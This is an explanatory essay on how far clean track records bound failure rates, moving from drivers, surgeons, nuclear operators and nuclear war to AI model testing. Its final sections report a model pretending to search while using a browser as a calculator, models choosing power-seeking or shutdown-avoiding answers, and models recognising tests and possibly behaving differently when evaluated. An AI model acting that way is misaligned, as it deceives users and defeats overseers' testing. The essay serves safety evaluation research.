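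The reasoning also fails if many cars can fail at once. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The harm from a failure like that grows with the size of the fleet, however many miles the cars have driven without incident.

A more basic objection is that the public bears the risk of the test. Neither person killed in the two fatal crashes was riding in a Waymo. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a woman along the road after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. None of these people had agreed to take part in a trial. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's article asked who had consulted citizens about whether they wanted such cars.

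Waymo answers that waiting also leads to deaths. It cites another RAND study, which modelled both releasing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release prevents more harm. The argument is strong if the first cars are slightly safer, but no company can show this from a few thousand driverless miles.

Being wrong about a newcomer's cars can do fairly little harm if someone is monitoring their crashes. If the cars had twice the human rate of injury crashes, a test like the one for a bad update would probably detect this within 2.5 million miles, after about nine more injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A regulator might reasonably accept that risk for the chance of a large improvement. But the test requires the company to disclose its mileage as well as its crashes. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that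 Teoh and colleagues judged at least possibly serious enough to report to the police, but without mileage figures the researchers could not tell whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

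## What a track record can show about human decision-makers

The human death rate that a driverless car has to beat is an average over more than 200 million licensed Americans. Together they drive so much that chance alone causes an error of only about 1% in a single year's average. The error in estimating any one driver's death rate is vastly larger, and the same problem arises with individual surgeons, reactor operators and heads of government.

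### One driver

Suppose a woman drives 13,500 miles a year, about the American average, for 63 years without a fatal crash. She covers roughly 850,000 miles. By the rule of three, her rate is below about 350 deaths per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. That limit is over 300 times the national average of about 1.1.

An average driver has a 99% chance of driving that far without a death, and a driver ten times as dangerous still has a 91% chance. A clean lifetime therefore hardly helps to tell them apart. Even if drivers differed so much that the worst tenth caused about four-fifths of all deaths, an insurer who started from the national average should lower its estimate for this woman by only about 9% after her whole driving life. (This assumes that drivers' rates follow a gamma distribution with a = 0.1.)

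Less serious crashes give more information. An average driver has about 1.6 reported crashes in a lifetime of 850,000 miles, which takes until about age 80. Having none over that distance rules out a crash rate of more than about twice the average.

A driving test lasts perhaps ten miles. If nobody dies during the test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 deaths per mile, which is too high to be useful. The examiner checks for mistakes that bad drivers make often, such as failing to give way or to notice a cyclist. An applicant who makes a dangerous mistake every five miles on average has an 86% chance of making at least one during the test. One who makes such a mistake every 1,000 miles has a 1% chance, and will almost certainly pass.

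The driving test shows that the applicant has basic skills and is not grossly incompetent. To estimate how often the applicant will kill someone, the licensing authority relies on the record of a reference class, the millions of people who have passed similar tests and together driven trillions of miles. Shared psychology and fear of punishment are also reasons to trust a new driver, but they don't provide an estimate of that rate.

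Borrowing a rate in this way works only if the applicant resembles the people in the class. The class of all licensed drivers is a poor match for a 17-year-old, because new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Insurers know this from the records of earlier new drivers, and charge them more. A narrower class usually resembles the applicant more closely but has fewer recorded miles, and a class of one brings the insurer back to the limit of 350. Passing the test must also mean the same thing for the applicant as it did for the others in the class. Someone who had memorised the test route and could drive nowhere else might pass, but other drivers' records would not help predict how that person drives.

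### Surgeons

Deaths are far more common per operation than per mile driven, so a surgeon's record ought to be more useful than a driver's. In June 2013, England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for named surgeons. Kate Walker and four colleagues asked in *The Lancet* that year whether such figures could identify a surgeon whose patients die at twice the usual rate.

In some specialties, most surgeons do too few operations for their death rates to reliably reveal poor performance. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), a typical bowel cancer surgeon did about ten operations a year and would have needed ten times as many for even a 60% chance of detecting poor performance. Over three years, about three-quarters of heart and hip fracture surgeons did enough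 operations, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of surgeons who removed all or part of the oesophagus or stomach did. Over five years, about a third of surgeons in each of the latter two groups did enough. Walker warned that low numbers lead to "false complacency", because a surgeon with an ordinary-looking death rate may still be dangerous.

Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, did a similar analysis for six kinds of operation, using the health service's published death rates and caseloads. The median colon cancer surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years. That caseload would reveal only about 20 in 100 surgeons with three times the usual death rate. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, an 80% chance of detecting a doubled death rate would require 300 operations, and the median surgeon had done 23 in two years.

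At the average death rate of 4.5%, the expected number of deaths in 300 operations is 13.5. As with road crashes, the number of deaths needed to detect a difference depends mainly on the size of the difference, so the other operations also require roughly 13.5 expected deaths.

| Operation | Average death rate | Typical number per surgeon in the published data | Number needed to detect a doubled rate |
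| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oesophagus or stomach cancer | 4.5% | 23 | 300 |
| Colon cancer | 3.0% | 55 | about 450 |
| Planned repair of an aortic aneurysm | 2.2% | 32 | about 610 |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% | 48 | about 3,400 |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% | 69 | about 17,000 |
| Weight-loss surgery | 0.07% | 75 | about 19,000 |

For the last two operations, Harrison and colleagues think that even a surgeon with five times the average death rate would probably retire before the figures had a good chance of exposing them. The health service rated every surgeon but one as acceptable, as one would expect whether or not some were dangerous.

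A less demanding threshold would catch more bad surgeons, but it would also wrongly flag more good ones. Up to about 2.5% of average surgeons would exceed the threshold in these calculations by chance, which could mean dozens of the roughly 3,300 surgeons in the data. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* considers a stricter threshold, which an average surgeon would exceed only one time in 1,000. A surgeon with 50 pancreatic operations a year would then count as an outlier only if their death rate were more than five times the average, or about eight deaths where one or two would be normal.

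Walker's team and Harrison and colleagues both recommend judging surgeons by more common outcomes than death. *Creating Individual Surgeon Performance Assessments* (Quinn, Bilimoria and colleagues, 2018) tested seven such measures, with average rates from 0.62% to 7.14%, on 123,141 operations by 2,724 surgeons in Illinois. Between 1 and 11 surgeons stood out on each of four measures, and none did on the other three. The median reliability, roughly the share of the observed differences between surgeons that reflects real differences rather than chance, was below 0.1 on every measure. The median surgeon had only 17 cases in 30 months, so even fairly common complications were too rare to tell most surgeons apart.

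Another possible reason is that surgeons differ less than people think. In *Variation in outcomes after metabolic bariatric surgery*, Bruinsma, Nienhuijs and colleagues (2025) analysed 30,610 weight-loss operations in the Netherlands. Individual surgeons accounted for at most 1.5% of the total variation in any outcome, while hospitals accounted for 2.7% to 15.2%. *The contribution of the anaesthetist to risk‐adjusted mortality after cardiac surgery* covers 110,769 British heart operations. In that study, the surgeon accounted for 4% of the variation in deaths and the patient's risk for almost all the rest.

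When an outcome is rare, most of the variation comes from luck, and even a small share due to surgeons can reflect a difference that patients would care about. In the Dutch study's statistical model, a share of 1.5% implies that a surgeon two standard deviations worse than average has nearly 60% higher odds of having to operate again. Such a surgeon is worth finding, but this increase is much smaller than a doubling or tripling of the rate, which is already hard to detect from the published figures.

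Unlike the Dutch study, the British one found no remaining effect of the hospital. Part of the reason may be that the Dutch outcomes included length of stay, which depends heavily on each hospital's discharge practices. Either way, a surgeon works with a team and may not get the same results with a different one. The British heart surgeons' society, SCTS, planned a quality programme for 2021 that would assess whole units rather than individual doctors.

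Publishing individual results may nevertheless have saved lives. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) compared planned bowel cancer operations in England before and after publication began. The share of patients who died within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the existing trend. Surgeons did not seem to be avoiding risky patients or exaggerating how ill their patients were. Death rates did not fall after emergency operations, which the published figures left out. This doesn't prove that publication caused the improvement. The national record, with about 1,500 deaths among nearly 60,000 operations, was large enough to reveal a fall of a quarter, but hardly any single surgeon's record would have been.

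### Calculating the chance of human error

Safety analysts at nuclear power stations need to know how likely operators are to make a serious mistake in an emergency. Emergencies are so rare that operators have almost no record of handling them, so analysts estimate the probabilities using a set of methods called human reliability analysis.

In the best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), an analyst divides an operator's task into small steps and looks up a basic error probability for each one in a handbook. The probability of skipping an item on a short checklist is about 0.001, and that of choosing the wrong switch from a row of similar ones is about 0.003. The analyst then multiplies these probabilities by factors for stress or inexperience, and lowers the estimate if there are chances to catch the mistake.

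Suppose a task involves both of these risks, so that it goes wrong about four times in 1,000. If a colleague checks the work and misses one mistake in ten, the probability of an uncorrected error falls to 0.0004. But the colleague may trust the first person's judgement or share the same misunderstanding. For this, THERP has formulas for several degrees of dependence. At the level that it calls high, the chance that the second person also fails rises from p to

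(1 + p) / 2

The colleague now misses 55% of the mistakes instead of 10%, so the probability of an uncorrected error is 0.0022. The same difficulty arises with several versions of a program, except that here the analyst chooses the degree of dependence by judgement.

HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) is quicker to use. The analyst assigns the whole task to one of a few general types, each with its own basic error probability. These range from 0.55 for an unfamiliar task done in a hurry with no real idea of the consequences, through 0.0004 for a very familiar and well-designed routine, to 0.00002 for responding to a command with the help of an automatic supervisory system. The analyst then picks the conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier m, and the analyst judges what proportion a of its full effect applies:

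P(error) = basic probability × [(m − 1)a + 1] × …

with one bracket for each condition. Take a task with a basic probability of 0.003. A shortage of time has a maximum multiplier of 11 and inexperience one of 3. If the analyst thinks that 40% of the first effect and 50% of the second apply, the brackets are 5 and 2, and the result is 0.03.

Both methods draw their numbers partly from experiments and industrial records and partly from expert judgement. Most of the estimated error probabilities for a single task lie between one in 10,000 and one in ten, far from ultra-high reliability. People run dangerous plants safely mainly because they can notice and correct mistakes and because the plant's other safeguards work.

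The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported a large test of these methods in a Norwegian research simulator, and its report *The International HRA Empirical Study* summarises the results. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated accidents, and thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail at particular actions. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who scored their performance did not know the predictions.

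In one scenario, a tube in a steam generator ruptured and the radiation indicators that normally reveal a rupture did not work. Seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the damaged generator. One team, using THERP together with ASEP, a simplified version of it, had predicted a failure probability of 0.02. If that had been right, the chance that seven or more of the 14 crews would fail would have been about 4 in a billion. Another team predicted 0.025 for an action at which every crew failed. The crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant while following the emergency procedures, but both teams had assumed that operators hardly need to diagnose anything at that stage.

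The errors went in both directions. In a scenario where the reactor lost its feedwater, some crews missed an early deadline for starting emergency cooling, but all of them started it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had expected missing the first deadline to make missing the second much more likely, and one team put the probability of the second failure at 0.312. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, although regulators often assume that a simple method will at least err on the safe side.

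*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up with four crews at an American plant. This time, several teams of analysts used the same methods. Most ranked the actions correctly by difficulty, but teams using the same method often gave probabilities that differed by a factor of up to about ten. Many again underestimated the hardest action, at which all four crews failed. They also disagreed widely about the easiest action, apparently because the field has no agreed error probability for good conditions. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread between calculations and experimental results at "close to three digits", which presumably means nearly a factor of 1,000.

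Human reliability analysis is therefore more useful for finding weak points than for supplying a failure rate. The simulator could test only predictions of high failure probabilities. If 14 crews all succeed at an action, the data rule out a failure probability above about 0.19 but cannot distinguish 0.01 from 0.0001. Checking a prediction of 0.001 would take about 3,000 failure-free runs of the same scenario, each with a crew that had not seen it before.

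### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

A surgeon who does ten operations a year has a personal record to assess, but decisions about nuclear war are so rare that we have to use the whole world's record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the danger has been constant, 81 years without nuclear war imply a rate below 3/81, or about 3.7% a year, at 95% confidence. The record is therefore consistent with a yearly risk near zero or one close to 3.7%, which would lead to very different futures.

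| Constant rate of nuclear war, per year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

Even if the risk of nuclear war were an alarming 1% a year, 81 years without one would be unsurprising. The evidence about any one leader is far weaker. For an American president who leaves office after eight years without starting a nuclear war, the upper limit on the rate is about 37% a year. Voters who trust a new president with the weapons are relying on the record of a few dozen leaders in nine countries, and the president has not had to pass even the equivalent of a driving test.

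The assumption of a constant rate is false. In 1945 one country had nuclear weapons, and now nine do. The superpowers built up huge arsenals and then dismantled most of them. They set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and new weapons have since shortened warning times. If the rate has varied, the 3.7% limit applies only to its average over the whole period. Someone who thinks the end of the Cold War changed the danger fundamentally can count only the 35 years since, which give a limit of about 8.6%, and someone who counts only the last five years gets a limit of 60%. As with a software update, each change in circumstances makes the old record weaker evidence about the current rate, though it is still some evidence if much has stayed the same.

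Near misses seem to offer more data. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several American missiles on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. An American training tape caused a similar scare in 1979. Suppose there have been k such events, none of which led to war. The rule of three puts the chance that a near miss leads to war below about 3/k, and near misses have happened at a rate of k/81 per year. Multiplying the two gives

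3/k × k/81 = 3/81

which is the same 3.7% as before, however many near misses there have been. The same thing happens when a company counts car crashes to learn about deaths.

Near misses help to estimate the risk only if someone knows more about them than how they ended. For example, historians can examine how many safeguards remained and whether another officer would have acted differently. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If that was right, this crisis alone contributed an average risk of 0.4% to 0.6% a year over the whole period. That figure would be much more informative than the 3.7% limit, but it depends on one man's impression. It is also hard to tell how close even a well-documented near miss came to war. Petrov's superiors, for example, might have recognised the false alarm too. Governments also keep such events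 secret, so the list is probably incomplete.

A clean record may be no evidence at all about the risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone. Such a war would leave nobody to look at the record, so everyone who looks at it will find it clean, whether the danger was small or large.

Philosophers disagree about this. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds like ours, half with a nuclear war rate of 3.7% a year and half with a rate of 0.1%, and any nuclear war kills everyone. After 81 years, about 25 of the dangerous worlds and 461 of the safer ones still have people. Someone who reasons as if drawn at random from all the survivors should be 95% sure of living in a safer world, so the clean record is strong evidence. But someone who believes there is only one world, and takes for granted being alive to ask the question, has no reason to move from the initial 50%.

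The disagreement matters mainly for wars that would end civilisation, where the selection effect weakens the clean record as evidence. Most possible uses of nuclear weapons would leave billions of survivors, and people would know if a country had dropped a single bomb in a regional war. The record is therefore fair evidence about nuclear use in general. For civilisation-ending wars, one would have to argue from smaller events, such as how often wars between nuclear powers begin and how easily they escalate.

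### Situations that people have never faced

All these records come from situations people have already faced. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai argues that people might fail badly in new ones, for much the same reason AI systems do. A machine-learning system often makes strange mistakes when its inputs differ from its training data, or when someone designs an input to fool it. Evolution and upbringing formed human values in a limited range of situations, and Wei Dai sees no reason to assume those values would work any better outside that range.

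Wei Dai worries that even an AI system that sincerely tries to help could push people into situations their track record doesn't cover. It could give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral development cannot keep up. It could create pleasures at least as hard to resist as the worst of today's addictive games. While trying to find out what people want most, it could in effect search for whatever makes their judgement fail. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Wei Dai accepts that new technology would cause some of this without AI, but expects AI to speed up such inventions more than the understanding of how to handle them.

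The second problem is that some people will deliberately use AI to manipulate other people's values for their own benefit. Wei Dai thinks such manipulation is easier to carry out than to defend against, because an attacker can measure whether the target now behaves as desired. A defender has to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, and nobody has a clear test for that. Wei Dai's companion essay, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, concludes that designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. It also suggests that AI could help, for instance by supporting people's moral reflection.

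Human history is good evidence that humanity can survive slow changes, but much weaker evidence that it can survive fast ones. People's ancestors lived in small bands, and most people now live among strangers in cities, governed by institutions those ancestors could not have imagined. On the whole people have adapted to such changes, but they usually had generations to do it. Some changes also went terribly wrong. Twentieth-century dictators with modern weapons and bureaucracies killed tens of millions of people.

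People rarely decide alone. They can notice that a situation is unfamiliar, ask for advice, wait, or vote a leader out. These checks work well against mistakes peculiar to one person. They are less reliable when a situation is hard for nearly everyone, because advisers and voters may then make the same mistake, just as separately written programs fail on the same hard inputs. No form of government has lasted long enough, under enough different conditions, for its record to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

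It is also unclear what would count as a failure. Anyone can see that an AI system is wrong if it labels a school bus as an ostrich, but if a new experience changes what people value, there may be nothing outside human values to show that the change was a mistake. This objection somewhat weakens the comparison with machine learning, but it does not refute the examples. Many addicts wish that they had never started, and people who have been deceived are usually angry when they find out. It is harder to say whether a change was a mistake when people would be content with it afterwards.

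Wei Dai does not estimate how likely such failures are, and an analogy with machine learning could not supply an estimate. It is hard to dispute the more modest claim that a clean record of familiar decisions cannot put an upper limit on the failure rate in unfamiliar ones, just as a software test cannot do so for situations the testers left out. People can still argue that the new decisions resemble the old ones, or take on new powers gradually and keep the early steps reversible. A parliament can reverse a bad law about addictive software by repealing it, but some decisions, such as a nuclear launch, cannot be reversed.

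## What testing can show about AI decision-makers

A bowel cancer surgeon may do ten operations a year, but an AI model can answer a thousand test prompts in minutes. If all thousand answers are acceptable, the rule of three puts the model's failure rate below 0.3% per prompt. Even a rate that low can mean many failures, because people use AI models so much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models answer billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean three million failures daily.

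| Clean tests | Upper limit on failures per use | Failures at that limit, with a billion uses a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 a day |
| 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion | about 1 a year |

After T tests with no failures, the upper limit on the expected number of failures in N later uses is 3N/T. To keep that limit to one failure, a developer needs three failure-free tests for every later use.

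Three bad answers a day would matter far more if each helped someone build a weapon than if each were merely rude. Suppose a developer will accept a 10% chance of even one catastrophic failure before a new model replaces the current one. This is roughly the risk that the aviation requirement allows a single system over the life of a large fleet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studies four models that OpenAI released within eight months, or about one every two months. In two months a model would have 60 billion uses, so its failure rate would have to be below about 1.8 in a trillion. Showing that would take 1.7 trillion tests without a failure.

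### Many copies and many tests

Butler and Finelli thought a tester could rarely afford more than ten fault-tolerant computers. This limit doesn't apply to AI models, because developers can copy a model onto every computer they have. A company that answers a billion prompts a day could run three billion tests in three days if it stopped serving customers. At a tenth of a cent per test, this would cost $3 million, which a large developer could easily pay. The 1.7 trillion tests would cost $1.7 billion. The copies would still need different prompts, and an automatic judge would have to check the answers.

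Running billions of tests is practical only if the tasks are short. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, may work for many hours. Three billion runs of ten hours each add up to 3.4 million years, the same total as for Butler and Finelli's ten-hour missions. A million copies running at once would need almost three and a half years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

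Language models also behave randomly in a way that most ordinary programs don't. They usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the likeliest token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Testing each prompt once will miss most such failures.

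### Estimating rates too low to observe

Researchers have tried to estimate very low failure rates without waiting for failures to happen on their own. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early attempt on models far smaller than any commercial one. They fed the models random strings of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next one. They chose tokens that came out as most likely between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion. They ran about 4.3 billion strings through each model to find the true rates, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

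One of the methods was importance sampling. The tester draws from an altered source in which failures are common, and then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures

Here k is the number of samples, p(x) is the probability of drawing x from the original source, and q(x) is its probability under the altered source. Suppose one in ten prompts drawn from the altered source causes a failure, and each failing prompt is a million times more likely under the altered source than under the original. Each failure then counts as a millionth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate under the original source is one in 10 million.

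The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and estimates the failure rate from the distribution's tail. One version splits these numbers into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples can stand in for about four billion. Like N-version programming, this has the weakness of assuming independence, in this case between the two parts.

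Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did better. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over prompts often finds no triggering input for the rarest events, and so estimates their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because the activation's parts are uncorrelated but not independent, though this error is less dangerous for a safety decision than a false estimate of zero.

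Angell and colleagues later applied importance sampling to the answers a model gives to one fixed prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer to correct for this. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare event. With only 128 samples per estimate, 95% of their estimates for the small model GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value for events rarer than one in 10 million. They could check this because most of their events were the appearance of a particular token. A model assigns a probability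 to every token at every step, including those it doesn't pick, so adding up the probabilities for that token gives an accurate reference value.

No such shortcut exists for an event like "the agent deleted a company's database". Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion runs. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about formulas for coincident failures.

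Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure completely. If a model can fail in two ways and the altered copy produces only one, the estimate will leave out the other, and there may be no sign of this in the samples. The formula is correct on average over all possible samples, but in practice the estimate will usually be too low. A safety claim needs an upper limit on the failure rate, and a search for failures provides one only if the tester knows it covered every way of failing.

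Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is far too low for anyone to have checked. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, it was 1.5 in 1,000, so a persistent user could get a harmful answer in an afternoon.

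### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small test to predict failures across a large number of prompts. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when a test has produced no failures, this measure distinguishes a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

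Much of the risk often comes from a few very dangerous prompts, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability will grow as people send more prompts. They first turn each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which

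ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the most dangerous of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert ψ back into a probability.

For the original probabilities p, this means that the magnitude of ln p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase, so the exponent for the top 0.01% would be −4.5.

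| Number of prompts | Forecast for the most dangerous one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

The chance that at least one of n prompts produces a failure, if the model answers each once, is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one prompt elicits a failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to. For 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, it is 63%.

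In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used prompts asking how to make one of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues tested between 100 and 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they made the same forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

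| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

These forecasts missed by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, and forecasting too high is the safer bias. Of the forecasts for 90,000 prompts made from 900, 86% were within a factor of ten.

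Most of these figures concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those containing a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but this case is easier because with a hundred answers they could only detect elicitation probabilities of around 1% or more. They also forecast how often a model would choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, and their errors for the highest probability were similarly small. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

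Jones and colleagues say their forecasts cover at most about three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times as many prompts as in the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses requires six. They think the method could be extended this far, and unlike the line that Butler and Finelli fitted to program A1, theirs has at least predicted something beyond the data. But the ten highest scores out of 1,000 cover only one order of magnitude, from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, so the line would have to continue for six times the length over which they fitted it. In the example above, a shrinking factor of 0.7 or 0.8 instead of 0.75 would change the forecast for a billion prompts from 1 in 12 to 1 in 5 or 1 in 37, which is tolerable. The error could be much larger if real users sent a kind of prompt that was missing from the test, and Jones and colleagues assume that they do not.

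### Replaying real conversations

The choice of prompts matters so much that some researchers treat it as part of the result. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure how often commercial models give absurdly long answers, without needing access to the models' internals. They start with prompts generated from random numbers, keep those with the longest answers, try variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, six rounds reach answers that the original prompts would produce one time in a million. Eshra and colleagues stress that the resulting probabilities allow comparisons between models but do not estimate how often such long answers occur in real use.

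OpenAI has tested models on inputs closer to the operational profile. Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have a new model write a replacement. They use automatic graders to count the failures and forecast how often the new model will fail after release. They then check the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the released model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of failure, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use.

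OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's forecasts of failure rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. When a failure's frequency changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of failure where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the only model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, the method was no better overall than assuming that every failure rate would stay the same.

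The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, which engineers can reduce. But 20 forecasts is a short record. If the forecasts were independent and equally difficult, the record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with one future forecast in seven missing by more than a factor of 21.

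OpenAI does not expect this method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, that rate means 5,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The method could measure rarer failures by simulating many more conversations or adding importance sampling, but for now it covers moderate failure rates, as Littlewood and Strigini's methods did for ordinary software.

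### Users, attackers and new models

Chance determines which inputs a control program receives, but an attacker chooses inputs because they cause failures, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. If one prompt in a billion always makes a model fail, and the model receives a billion prompts a day, it fails about once a day. If someone then posts that prompt online and 10,000 people try it each day, the failure rate rises about 10,000-fold, although the model has not changed. An attacker can also repeat a prompt that rarely works. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one.

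Ordinary users change the operational profile too. In the conversations Williams and colleagues studied, the typical failure rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI caused part of that variation by changing the models' instructions and surroundings while they were in service. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one month is only a rough guide to the next month's rate.

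The argument that a new version is no worse than the old one, which a manufacturer might make for a software update, is weak for AI models. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, a successor to a model that had been in use for only a few months. In OpenAI's simulations of its own employees' coding work, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. An old model's record is still useful for failures that change little from one model to the next, which explains why it predicted GPT-5.4's rates so well. It is least useful for the new kinds of failure that are most important for a safety test to find.

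### When a model recognises a test

A language model may pick up clues that it is in a test and act differently, whereas a program that controls a valve behaves the same way in a test as in real use if it receives the same inputs. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each family of commercial models the newest did best. The scores also depended on which model wrote the real conversations, so small differences between models may mean little.

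OpenAI's tests were much easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones.

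In the worst case, a model never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of n tests, only the others can reveal a failure, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to

3 / [(1 − r)n]

If r is 98.9%, a million clean tests count as only 11,000. At a billion uses a day, the upper limit on failures then rises from 3,000 a day to about 273,000. If r is 100%, the tests set no limit.

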